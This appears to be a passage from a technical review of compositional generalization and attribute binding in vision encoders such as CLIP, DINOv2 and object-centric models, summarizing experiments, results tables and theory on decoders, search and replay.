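A third approach is to make images of things that are unlikely to be in any training set. In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (2024), Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah combined 140 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and gave all 140,000 phrases to an image generator. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-AO, includes images of a straw bathtub, a purple crayfish and a fluffy warplane. Uselis and colleagues later used it to measure angles between factors.

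People checked that each generated image showed both the object and the attribute. Abbasi and colleagues then removed every object-attribute pair whose two words appeared in the same caption in LAION or three other collections. Finally, they searched those collections for the images most similar to each generated image, and people discarded the generated images that had close matches. About 60,000 images of 21,000 pairs remained.

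CLIP had to choose the right pair from all 21,000 using text prompts. The table also includes a second experiment on two Shapes3D images that differ only in the object's colour. Abbasi and colleagues swapped numbers between the two images' embeddings, starting with those most important for colour, until CLIP chose the caption with the other colour. If only a few swaps are enough, the colour information is concentrated in a few numbers.

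| Training data | Image encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet-AO | Numbers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | 40 |
| LAION | ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 60 |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 90 |
| OpenAI's private set | ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 5 |
| OpenAI's private set | ViT-B/16 | 49.2% | 10 |
| OpenAI's private set | ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 30 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC) | ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 200 |
| YFCC | ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 250 |

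An accuracy of 65% among 21,000 options is hard to explain without some recombination, if the pairs really were absent from training. The training data mattered more than the size of the encoder. LAION's ViT-L/14 scored 12 points higher than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. More data wasn't always better, since a model trained on an unfiltered collection did worse than one trained on a filtered version with 7 billion fewer images.

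Abbasi and colleagues argue that disentanglement, where different numbers in the embedding encode different factors, is crucial for generalizing to new pairs. Several measures of disentanglement rose with accuracy across models, more clearly for text embeddings than for image ones. They suggest that language separates objects from attributes, and that training CLIP to match images with text passes this separation to the image encoder. The swapping experiment supports their argument only in part. Among models trained on the same data, the more accurate ones needed fewer swaps, but all of OpenAI's models needed fewer than any of LAION's despite being less accurate. Better training data could also raise both disentanglement and accuracy without one causing the other.

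The dataset's pairs may not be new to OpenAI's CLIP models, because nobody outside OpenAI could search the models' private training set. The human checks remove images that don't match the prompt, but they also limit the dataset to combinations that the image generator could draw. A generator trained on web images may fail on the same combinations that are difficult for CLIP, which would make the remaining pairs easier than average.

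### Near-duplicates and the frequency of pairs

High accuracy on unusual images might also come from near-copies in the training data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, have near-duplicates in LAION-400M. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

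They then removed every training image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet image did, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so near-copies can't explain most of its success. Kempf and colleagues suggest that recombination may explain the remaining accuracy. But the pruned data could still contain sketches of the same classes that were less similar to the test images, so the combinations weren't necessarily missing. Kempf and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which CLIP, trained only on natural images, generalized about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet.

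Wiedemer and colleagues' result might suggest that only the frequency of single objects matters. Qu and Xie tested this by measuring how often two words occur together compared with chance. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in a caption. It is zero if the words meet as often as chance predicts, and negative if they meet less often, however common each word is.

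Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each combined an ImageNet object with a second object, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the first. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs than for the highest-scoring 5%. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.97, but it must be based on averages over groups of images, because the answer for a single image is either right or wrong. The 14-point gap is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect. Using a much larger encoder reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

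Generated images of unusual pairs of objects may show the main object less clearly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of second objects onto real photographs. The gap was still 10 points, even though the pasted pictures could affect the main object's appearance only by covering part of it.

These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues, who didn't test whether pair frequency would improve their predictions. The tasks also differ. In retrieval, the caption can describe both objects, so recognizing either one helps. In Qu and Xie's test, the second object is useful only as a hint about the first, and an unusual pairing makes that hint misleading.

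If a model recognized each part independently, it would do equally well on common and rare pairs of objects, so higher accuracy on common pairs is evidence against recombination. Higher accuracy on objects that are common individually is compatible with recombination, because a model has to learn parts before it can combine them. CLIP recognizes many combinations that were probably absent from its training data, and its accuracy on them depends on how well it recognizes the parts. But it does better when the combination itself was in the training data, by 7 to 16 points for sketches in the experiments of Kempf and colleagues. Only those experiments controlled the training data directly, and they used small models, so the size of this advantage in a large CLIP model is still uncertain.

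### DINO

No study appears to have counted or controlled the combinations in a DINO encoder's pretraining data, which has no captions to search. Brady and colleagues, for example, didn't check which of their held-out animal-background pairs were already in the encoders' pretraining data.

The closest controlled evidence about DINO comes from Kempf and colleagues' supervised classifiers, which also learned without captions. The classifiers' accuracy on sketches of the 15 held-out classes fell from 27.4% to 22.2% when training included sketches of the other 330 classes, a larger drop than CLIP's. But this bias comes from class labels, so the result may not apply to DINO, which doesn't use them.

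The original DINO would be the easiest version to check, because it learned only from ImageNet, whose images are public. For the same reason, *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) used it instead of DINOv2 in an experiment on art styles, which are almost absent from ImageNet. ImageNet's labels name the main object in each photograph, and an image tagger like the one Wiedemer and colleagues used could add the backgrounds. Researchers could then compare DINO's accuracy on pairs of animal and background that occur in ImageNet and pairs that don't. A stricter test would train DINO twice, with and without photographs of certain pairs, and fit the same readout on both encoders without using those pairs. Any difference in accuracy on those pairs would then come from the encoders' training images.

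## Scenes with several objects, and alternatives to a plain encoder

Most test images so far contained a single object, so if a classifier answers "red" and "cube", there is no doubt about what is red. But if the image shows a red cube and a blue sphere, the answer "red, blue, cube, sphere" leaves out which colour goes with which shape. Binding is the ability to match each property to its object.

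Binding attributes to the right objects is different from recognizing a new combination of attributes. A model that has never seen a purple cube might label one correctly when it is alone, but mix up the colours when a green sphere is next to it. Another model might have memorized 23 coloured shapes and bind their colours correctly in any scene, but fail to recognize a 24th.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, say that a model binds concepts only if it recognizes both factor values and objects. It recognizes factor values if every value present in the scene scores higher than every absent one. It recognizes objects if every object present scores higher than every absent combination of values.

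### Why a sum of factor vectors cannot bind

Additive structure helps with single objects but causes trouble here. Suppose a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings, and each of those is a sum of factor vectors. Then

z(red cube, blue sphere) = u(red) + v(cube) + u(blue) + v(sphere),

z(blue cube, red sphere) = u(blue) + v(cube) + u(red) + v(sphere).

Both sums contain the same four vectors, so the two scenes have the same embedding and no readout, even one with hidden layers, can distinguish them. Adding vectors for "left" and "right" doesn't help, because the sum still doesn't record which object is on the left.

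Multiplying each object's colour by its shape solves the problem. Let red be 1 and blue −1, let cube be 1 and sphere −1, and let each object contribute the product of its two numbers. The red cube and the blue sphere contribute 1 each, for a total of 2, while the blue cube and the red sphere contribute −1 each, for a total of −2. Adding this total to the embedding as one extra number is enough to distinguish the scenes.

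More generally, if o is the embedding of a single object, the two scenes differ by

o(red cube) + o(blue sphere) − o(blue cube) − o(red sphere).

This is zero whenever the object embeddings are additive. So if an encoder sums its object embeddings, only their departures from additive structure can encode binding. Even small departures can be enough, because a readout can amplify a small but consistent difference.

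### CLIP on two-object scenes

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test. The researchers rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and used 14 of the 24 combinations for training and eight for the final test. CLIP chose among five labels for each image, so chance accuracy was 20%. If the image showed a red cube and a yellow sphere and the correct label was "red cube", the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube".

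| Model | One object, held-out combinations | Two objects, training combinations | Two objects, held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.4% | 27.0% | 31.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 86.9% | 0.25% |
| CLIP's images, summed word vectors | 85.2% | 32.5% | 21.4% |

The unchanged CLIP model was not trained on these images, so nothing was held out from it in the usual sense. Its accuracy of 31.4% is close to the one in three expected from a model that detects all four values and then picks at random among the three labels that use them. Over 98% of its mistakes had only one wrong word, which fits this account.

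In the last row, Lewis and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with trained word vectors and added the vectors for the two words. This can't work for two objects. For any image embedding, the scores for "red cube" and "yellow sphere" add up to the same total as those for "red sphere" and "yellow cube", so the two correct labels can't both outscore the two swapped ones. The text embeddings therefore can't be purely additive either.

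The fine-tuned model's 0.25% is far below chance. The model probably learned a bias toward labels that had been correct in training, much as Kempf and colleagues' models avoided classes missing from the training sketches. Correcting for that bias raised the score of another version of CLIP, in which only the word embeddings were tuned, from 88.7% to 96.3% on single objects, but it didn't help with two objects, so the bias isn't the whole problem.

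In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh criticize the single-object labels because CLIP learned to match images with whole captions. In a scene with a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong label "yellow cube" still mentions something about both objects. They therefore asked CLIP to choose between a full caption and the same caption with the colours swapped. Its accuracy was still close to chance, at 56% on scenes of simple shapes (CLEVR) and 50% on pairs of coloured animals (PUG:SPARE).

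### What CLIP's embeddings contain

Linear readouts can recover an object's colour from CLIP's image embeddings with 96% accuracy on CLEVR. Koishigarina and colleagues compare this with 12%, the accuracy of guessing among eight colours. A stricter baseline is to guess between the colours of the two objects in the scene. This would be right about 56% of the time, because the objects share a colour in one scene out of eight and half the guesses in the other scenes would be correct. An encoder that the researchers trained only to list the colours present reached 66%. CLIP's 96% is well above both figures, so its image embeddings do contain information about which object has which colour.

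Perhaps only the comparison between image and text needs fixing. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both of CLIP's encoders frozen and replaced its usual score, x · y, with x · Ay, where x is the image embedding, y is the caption embedding, and A is a matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

But these tests held out pairs of objects, not individual objects. "Brown cube and blue sphere" might be in training and "brown cube and red cylinder" in the test. The appendix describes this split correctly. The main text suggests that individual colour-shape pairs were held out, but the readouts couldn't have scored 96% that way, because without any brown cubes in training, the readout for cubes could never have learned to output "brown".

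The matrix scored 1.29% on the data of Lewis and colleagues, which holds out colour-shape pairs from training. It scored 94.3% when Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled that data so that every pair appeared in training. A linear map can therefore recover binding for combinations seen in training, but this doesn't generalize to new ones.

Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation in their paper on binding. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, separately for each position in the scene description. Sums of these vectors accounted for 84% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of PUG:SPARE scenes and 86% in DINOv2's, compared with 53% for an untrained encoder. If one subtracts the vector for a red cube from a scene's embedding and adds the one for a blue cube, a readout identifies the result as a scene with a blue cube. On CLEVR,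 such edits worked 98% of the time for both CLIP and DINOv2.

This explains why readouts succeed, since they can detect the vector of each familiar object. Handling a new object also requires a rule that produces its vector from its colour and shape. Uselis and colleagues report that a simple neural network can't capture such a rule for CLIP, because the way colour and shape relate to the vector seems to differ from one combination to the next. The image and text encoders may therefore have memorized different vectors for the same objects, in which case nothing would make their vectors for a new object match.

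They also trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes with several objects. When the training data contained few combinations, the models recognized the colours and shapes of new objects but couldn't bind each colour to its shape. When it contained enough combinations, they did both, and their embeddings then contained multiplicative interactions between factors, as in the example with 1 and −1. Using one vector per image therefore doesn't necessarily cause the failure seen in CLIP.

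### One vector or many

A single vector may still represent a crowded scene poorly. In the CLEVR experiments of Koishigarina and colleagues, the readouts' accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% as they added more, although answers for the larger scenes had to name every colour of the target shape.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure the loss in bits. Let O be the list of objects in a scene and Z its embedding. They define binding information as

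I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

the reduction in uncertainty about O that comes from knowing Z. A second version, I(O; Z | F), removes whatever already follows from F, the list of factor values present. Suppose half of the scenes show a red cube and a blue sphere, and the other half a blue cube and a red sphere. F is the same in both cases, so one bit of uncertainty remains. An additive embedding supplies none of that bit, and an embedding that binds perfectly supplies all of it.

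The estimate of H(O | Z) is the average loss of fitted readouts, which can't be lower than the true uncertainty. A weak readout therefore makes the estimate of I(O; Z) too low. The second version subtracts one estimate from another, so it can be too high or too low.

In pretrained vision transformers, the summary vector contained less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch embeddings contained almost all of it. Recovering much of the information in the summary vector required a quadratic readout, which can multiply pairs of the vector's numbers. These results are compatible with CLIP's high linear scores, because naming the colour of one shape in a two-object scene is much easier than listing every object in scenes where objects share values or hide each other.

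### Answering questions with one vector per object

Even if the patches contain nearly all the information about a scene, a model still has to work out which patches belong together. Object-centric encoders do this in advance by compressing the patches into a few vectors, ideally one per object. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this approach helps with new combinations.

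Their CLEVRTex scenes contain three to six objects, which vary in shape (eight options), size (three) and material (eight), giving 192 kinds of object. They held out 20% of these kinds for testing and trained on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard), using 40,000 images for each training set. In the easy set, nearly every pair of shape and material still occurs in some size, so the missing combinations are mostly specific triples of shape, size and material. The hard set has about 38 kinds of object, so at least 26 of the 64 pairs of shape and material are missing.

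The model answers questions about each image with "yes", "no", a number or a factor value. A small transformer with two layers, or a larger one with five, receives the question and the image's vectors. DINOv2 supplies 256 patch embeddings and SigLIP 2 supplies 196. The object-centric versions pass these embeddings through Slot Attention to get seven vectors, enough for six objects and the background. Kapl and colleagues trained this step without labels, by reconstructing the patch embeddings from the seven vectors.

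The table gives accuracy on scenes made of held-out objects, in per cent.

| Input to the answer model | Small: easy | Small: medium | Small: hard | Large: easy | Large: medium | Large: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOv2, object vectors | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| SigLIP 2, patches | 74.1 | 65.6 | 51.4 | 88.0 | 76.7 | 58.4 |
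| SigLIP 2, object vectors | 83.4 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 86.9 | 76.9 | 59.3 |
| True factor values | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
| Question only | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

With the small answer model, object vectors scored higher than DINOv2's patches by 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points at the easy, medium and hard difficulty levels. With the large answer model, the differences were −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1 points. A larger answer model can apparently do much of the grouping of patches into objects itself. The loss at the easy level may come from having too few object vectors, because using eleven instead of seven raised the score from 82.5% to 85.7%, level with the patches.

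The gains are also mostly limited to CLEVRTex. On Super-CLEVR (vehicles) and MOVi-C (household objects), object vectors from DINOv2 changed accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 points with the small model and by −3.5 to +0.4 points with the large one.

Compression alone doesn't explain the gains. Kapl and colleagues also reduced DINOv2's patches to seven vectors with an attention layer trained along with the answer model, and accuracy on CLEVRTex fell at every level. Clustering the patches into a similar number of vectors gave far lower accuracy. However, the object-centric models trained for 300,000 steps on images from each benchmark's training set, while DINOv2 got no further training. Some of their lead may come from that exposure to the benchmark's textures. A version of DINOv2 adapted to the same images without object vectors would be a better comparison.

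Object vectors save computation. With DINOv2's patches, the answer model needs about four times as much computation per step. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, the patches caught up with the object vectors after 1.5 times as much total computation, and led by 3.5 points after three times as much. These figures leave out the computation used to train the object-centric models.

Diversity again mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium one.

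### When the encoder is not to blame

In the "True factor values" row of the table, an oracle gives the answer model a correct description of every visible object. On scenes made of training objects, the large model with this input scored at least 99.6% at every level of CLEVRTex. On held-out objects it scored 76.2% at the hard level, a drop of 23 points that no image encoder could have caused. Because it was trained on only 38 kinds of object, the answer model may have learned to treat "small red leather teapot" as one unit instead of as separate values.

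DINOv2's patches led to a drop of 37 points at the same level, from 92.9% to 55.4%. The encoder doesn't account for the whole drop, and subtracting 23 from 37 doesn't give its share, because errors in reading the image and errors in combining values may overlap.

At the medium level, though, the oracle lost only 2 points on held-out objects, while DINOv2 lost 23. On the easy version of MOVi-C, the oracle lost 3 and DINOv2 lost 19. The answer model can evidently handle new combinations in these cases if it gets clean values, so the problem must be in the embeddings or in how the answer model learns to read them. Deciding between the two would require separating decodability from transfer, as with simple readouts.

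### Constraints on a decoder and on an encoder

Object vectors still come from an encoder, which maps an image directly to a description. Brady and colleagues argue that a model can generalize to new combinations more easily if it learns a decoder, which maps a description to an image, and then searches for the description that produces the given image. Their encoders trained from scratch on labels failed almost completely on animals with new backgrounds.

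Let s₁ describe an animal, s₂ a background, and let the image be x = f(s₁, s₂). In the simplest case of the theory,

f(s₁, s₂) = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂).

Here the additive structure is in the pixels instead of the embedding. If it holds and the training images satisfy some conditions, what the decoder learns from some combinations determines its output for the rest. The full theory also allows polynomial interactions of limited degree between the parts.

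A developer can easily impose this on a decoder, either by adding the outputs of two networks or by penalizing the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂s₁∂s₂, which should be zero. The penalty is the same for every dataset, and a developer can also apply it to held-out combinations, for example by pairing the description of a penguin from one image with that of a desert from another.

The encoder has to compute the inverse of f, which can look quite different. Suppose the description consists of two numbers, a and b, and the image of two pixels, x₁ = a + b and x₂ = b + a². The decoder never multiplies a by b. But x₁ − x₂ = a − a², so for a below ½ the encoder has to compute

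a = (1 − √(1 − 4(x₁ − x₂))) / 2.

This formula mixes the two pixels inside a square root, and a different additive decoder would need a different formula. Preventing the encoder from mixing pixels would therefore rule out the correct encoder.

When an image has only as many pixel values as description numbers, Brady and colleagues can derive a condition on the derivatives of every correct encoder, and one could enforce it. Real images have far more pixel values, so the possible images form a thin surface in the space of all pixel values, and the encoder only has to be correct on that surface. They prove that with n description numbers and at least n³ pixel values, a correct encoder's first and second derivatives at any one point can be almost anything. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the proof covers up to 53 description numbers, although they expect the result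 to hold for many more.

A usable constraint remains only in directions along the surface. A developer could estimate these directions near the training images, but can't write down the constraint in advance for the held-out combinations because there are no images near them to estimate the directions from.

Choosing a special architecture doesn't obviously help either. Suppose a family of encoders contains the inverse of every additive decoder, and also the sum of any two of its members. The decoder x₁ = a + bᵏ, x₂ = b has the inverse a = x₁ − x₂ᵏ. The decoder x₁ = −a − (−b)ᵏ, x₂ = −b has the inverse a = −x₁ − x₂ᵏ. Their sum is −2x₂ᵏ, which depends only on a power of one pixel. Brady and colleagues repeat this construction to obtain every polynomial, so the family can approximate any continuous function and choosing it doesn't constrain the encoder. But the sum of two ordinary networks of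 a fixed size can't always be represented by another network of that size, so this argument applies mainly to kernel methods and extremely wide networks.

Even where the theory applies, it doesn't show that encoders must fail, because training may favour a good solution without an explicit constraint. In Brady and colleagues' experiments, encoders trained from scratch were almost perfect on new pairs of non-overlapping animals.

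### Search and replay

A decoder alone doesn't recognize what is in an image, so Brady and colleagues use two methods to invert it. Both start with the version of their model trained without labels. Its encoder summarizes each image in three slots, two for animals and one for the background, and its decoder reconstructs the image from those slots.

Search happens when a new image arrives:

1. The encoder makes a first guess at the slots.
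2. The decoder draws an image from them.
3. The program measures the squared difference between this drawing and the real image.
4. It adjusts the slots slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this several hundred times.
5. A linear readout names the animals and the background from the final slots.

The researchers also add a term that favours slots for which the readout gives an answer with high confidence. The readout was fitted on labels from the training combinations, so some of the benefit of search may come from those labels rather than from the decoder.

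Replay happens before testing:

1. The program takes slots from different training images and recombines them, for example a penguin from a snow scene with the background from a desert scene.
2. The decoder draws the new combination.
3. The encoder g learns to recover the slots s from the drawing by minimizing |s − g(f(s))|², while the decoder f stays fixed.

After 15,000 such steps, the encoder can process a new image in a single pass.

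On new pairs of animal and background, replay raised the share of images with all three labels right from 7.9% to 83.4%, and adding search raised it further. For new pairs of animal and texture, replay wasn't possible because a slot represents an animal together with its texture, so the program can't exchange one without the other. Search still improved accuracy for every encoder tested.

The strict form of the decoder seems to matter less than the theory suggests. A more flexible decoder without the penalty on interactions reached 78.5% with replay. Separate slots may matter more, since search helped much less with a convolutional decoder that used one undivided vector, though that decoder also had a different architecture.

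An encoder that scores 83% after replay can clearly represent the right answer for most new combinations. It failed before replay because its training didn't teach it how to handle them, and the decoder supplied the missing training by generating synthetic examples.

### Data efficiency

Large-scale pretraining can fill the same gap with real images. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 also reach high accuracy on the study's held-out combinations, without search or replay. The disagreement is therefore about how much data an encoder needs, not what it can achieve.

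The training set for new backgrounds has only 11,520 images, compared with 1.28 million for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and tens of billions of image-text pairs for SigLIP 2. This difference matters to Brady and colleagues because children learn to see from far less varied experience, mostly in the same few places. Their argument is weaker for someone who can download a pretrained encoder, but the approaches can be combined, and replay also improved results when it started from a pretrained encoder.

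Decoders reduce the data needed but require more computation. A training step took about 55 milliseconds for an encoder trained with labels and 366 milliseconds with a decoder added. Search took about 215 milliseconds per step for a batch of 32 images, so 750 steps take roughly five seconds per image. That is too slow for many uses, whereas replay adds computation only during training.

The theory's assumptions may also fail on ordinary photographs. It requires each image to have only one possible description, which isn't true if one object hides most of another. It also allows only limited interactions between objects, which may not cover complex shadows and reflections. The experiments don't show how much this matters, because they used 32 animals on 10 backgrounds, and the animals never hid one another.
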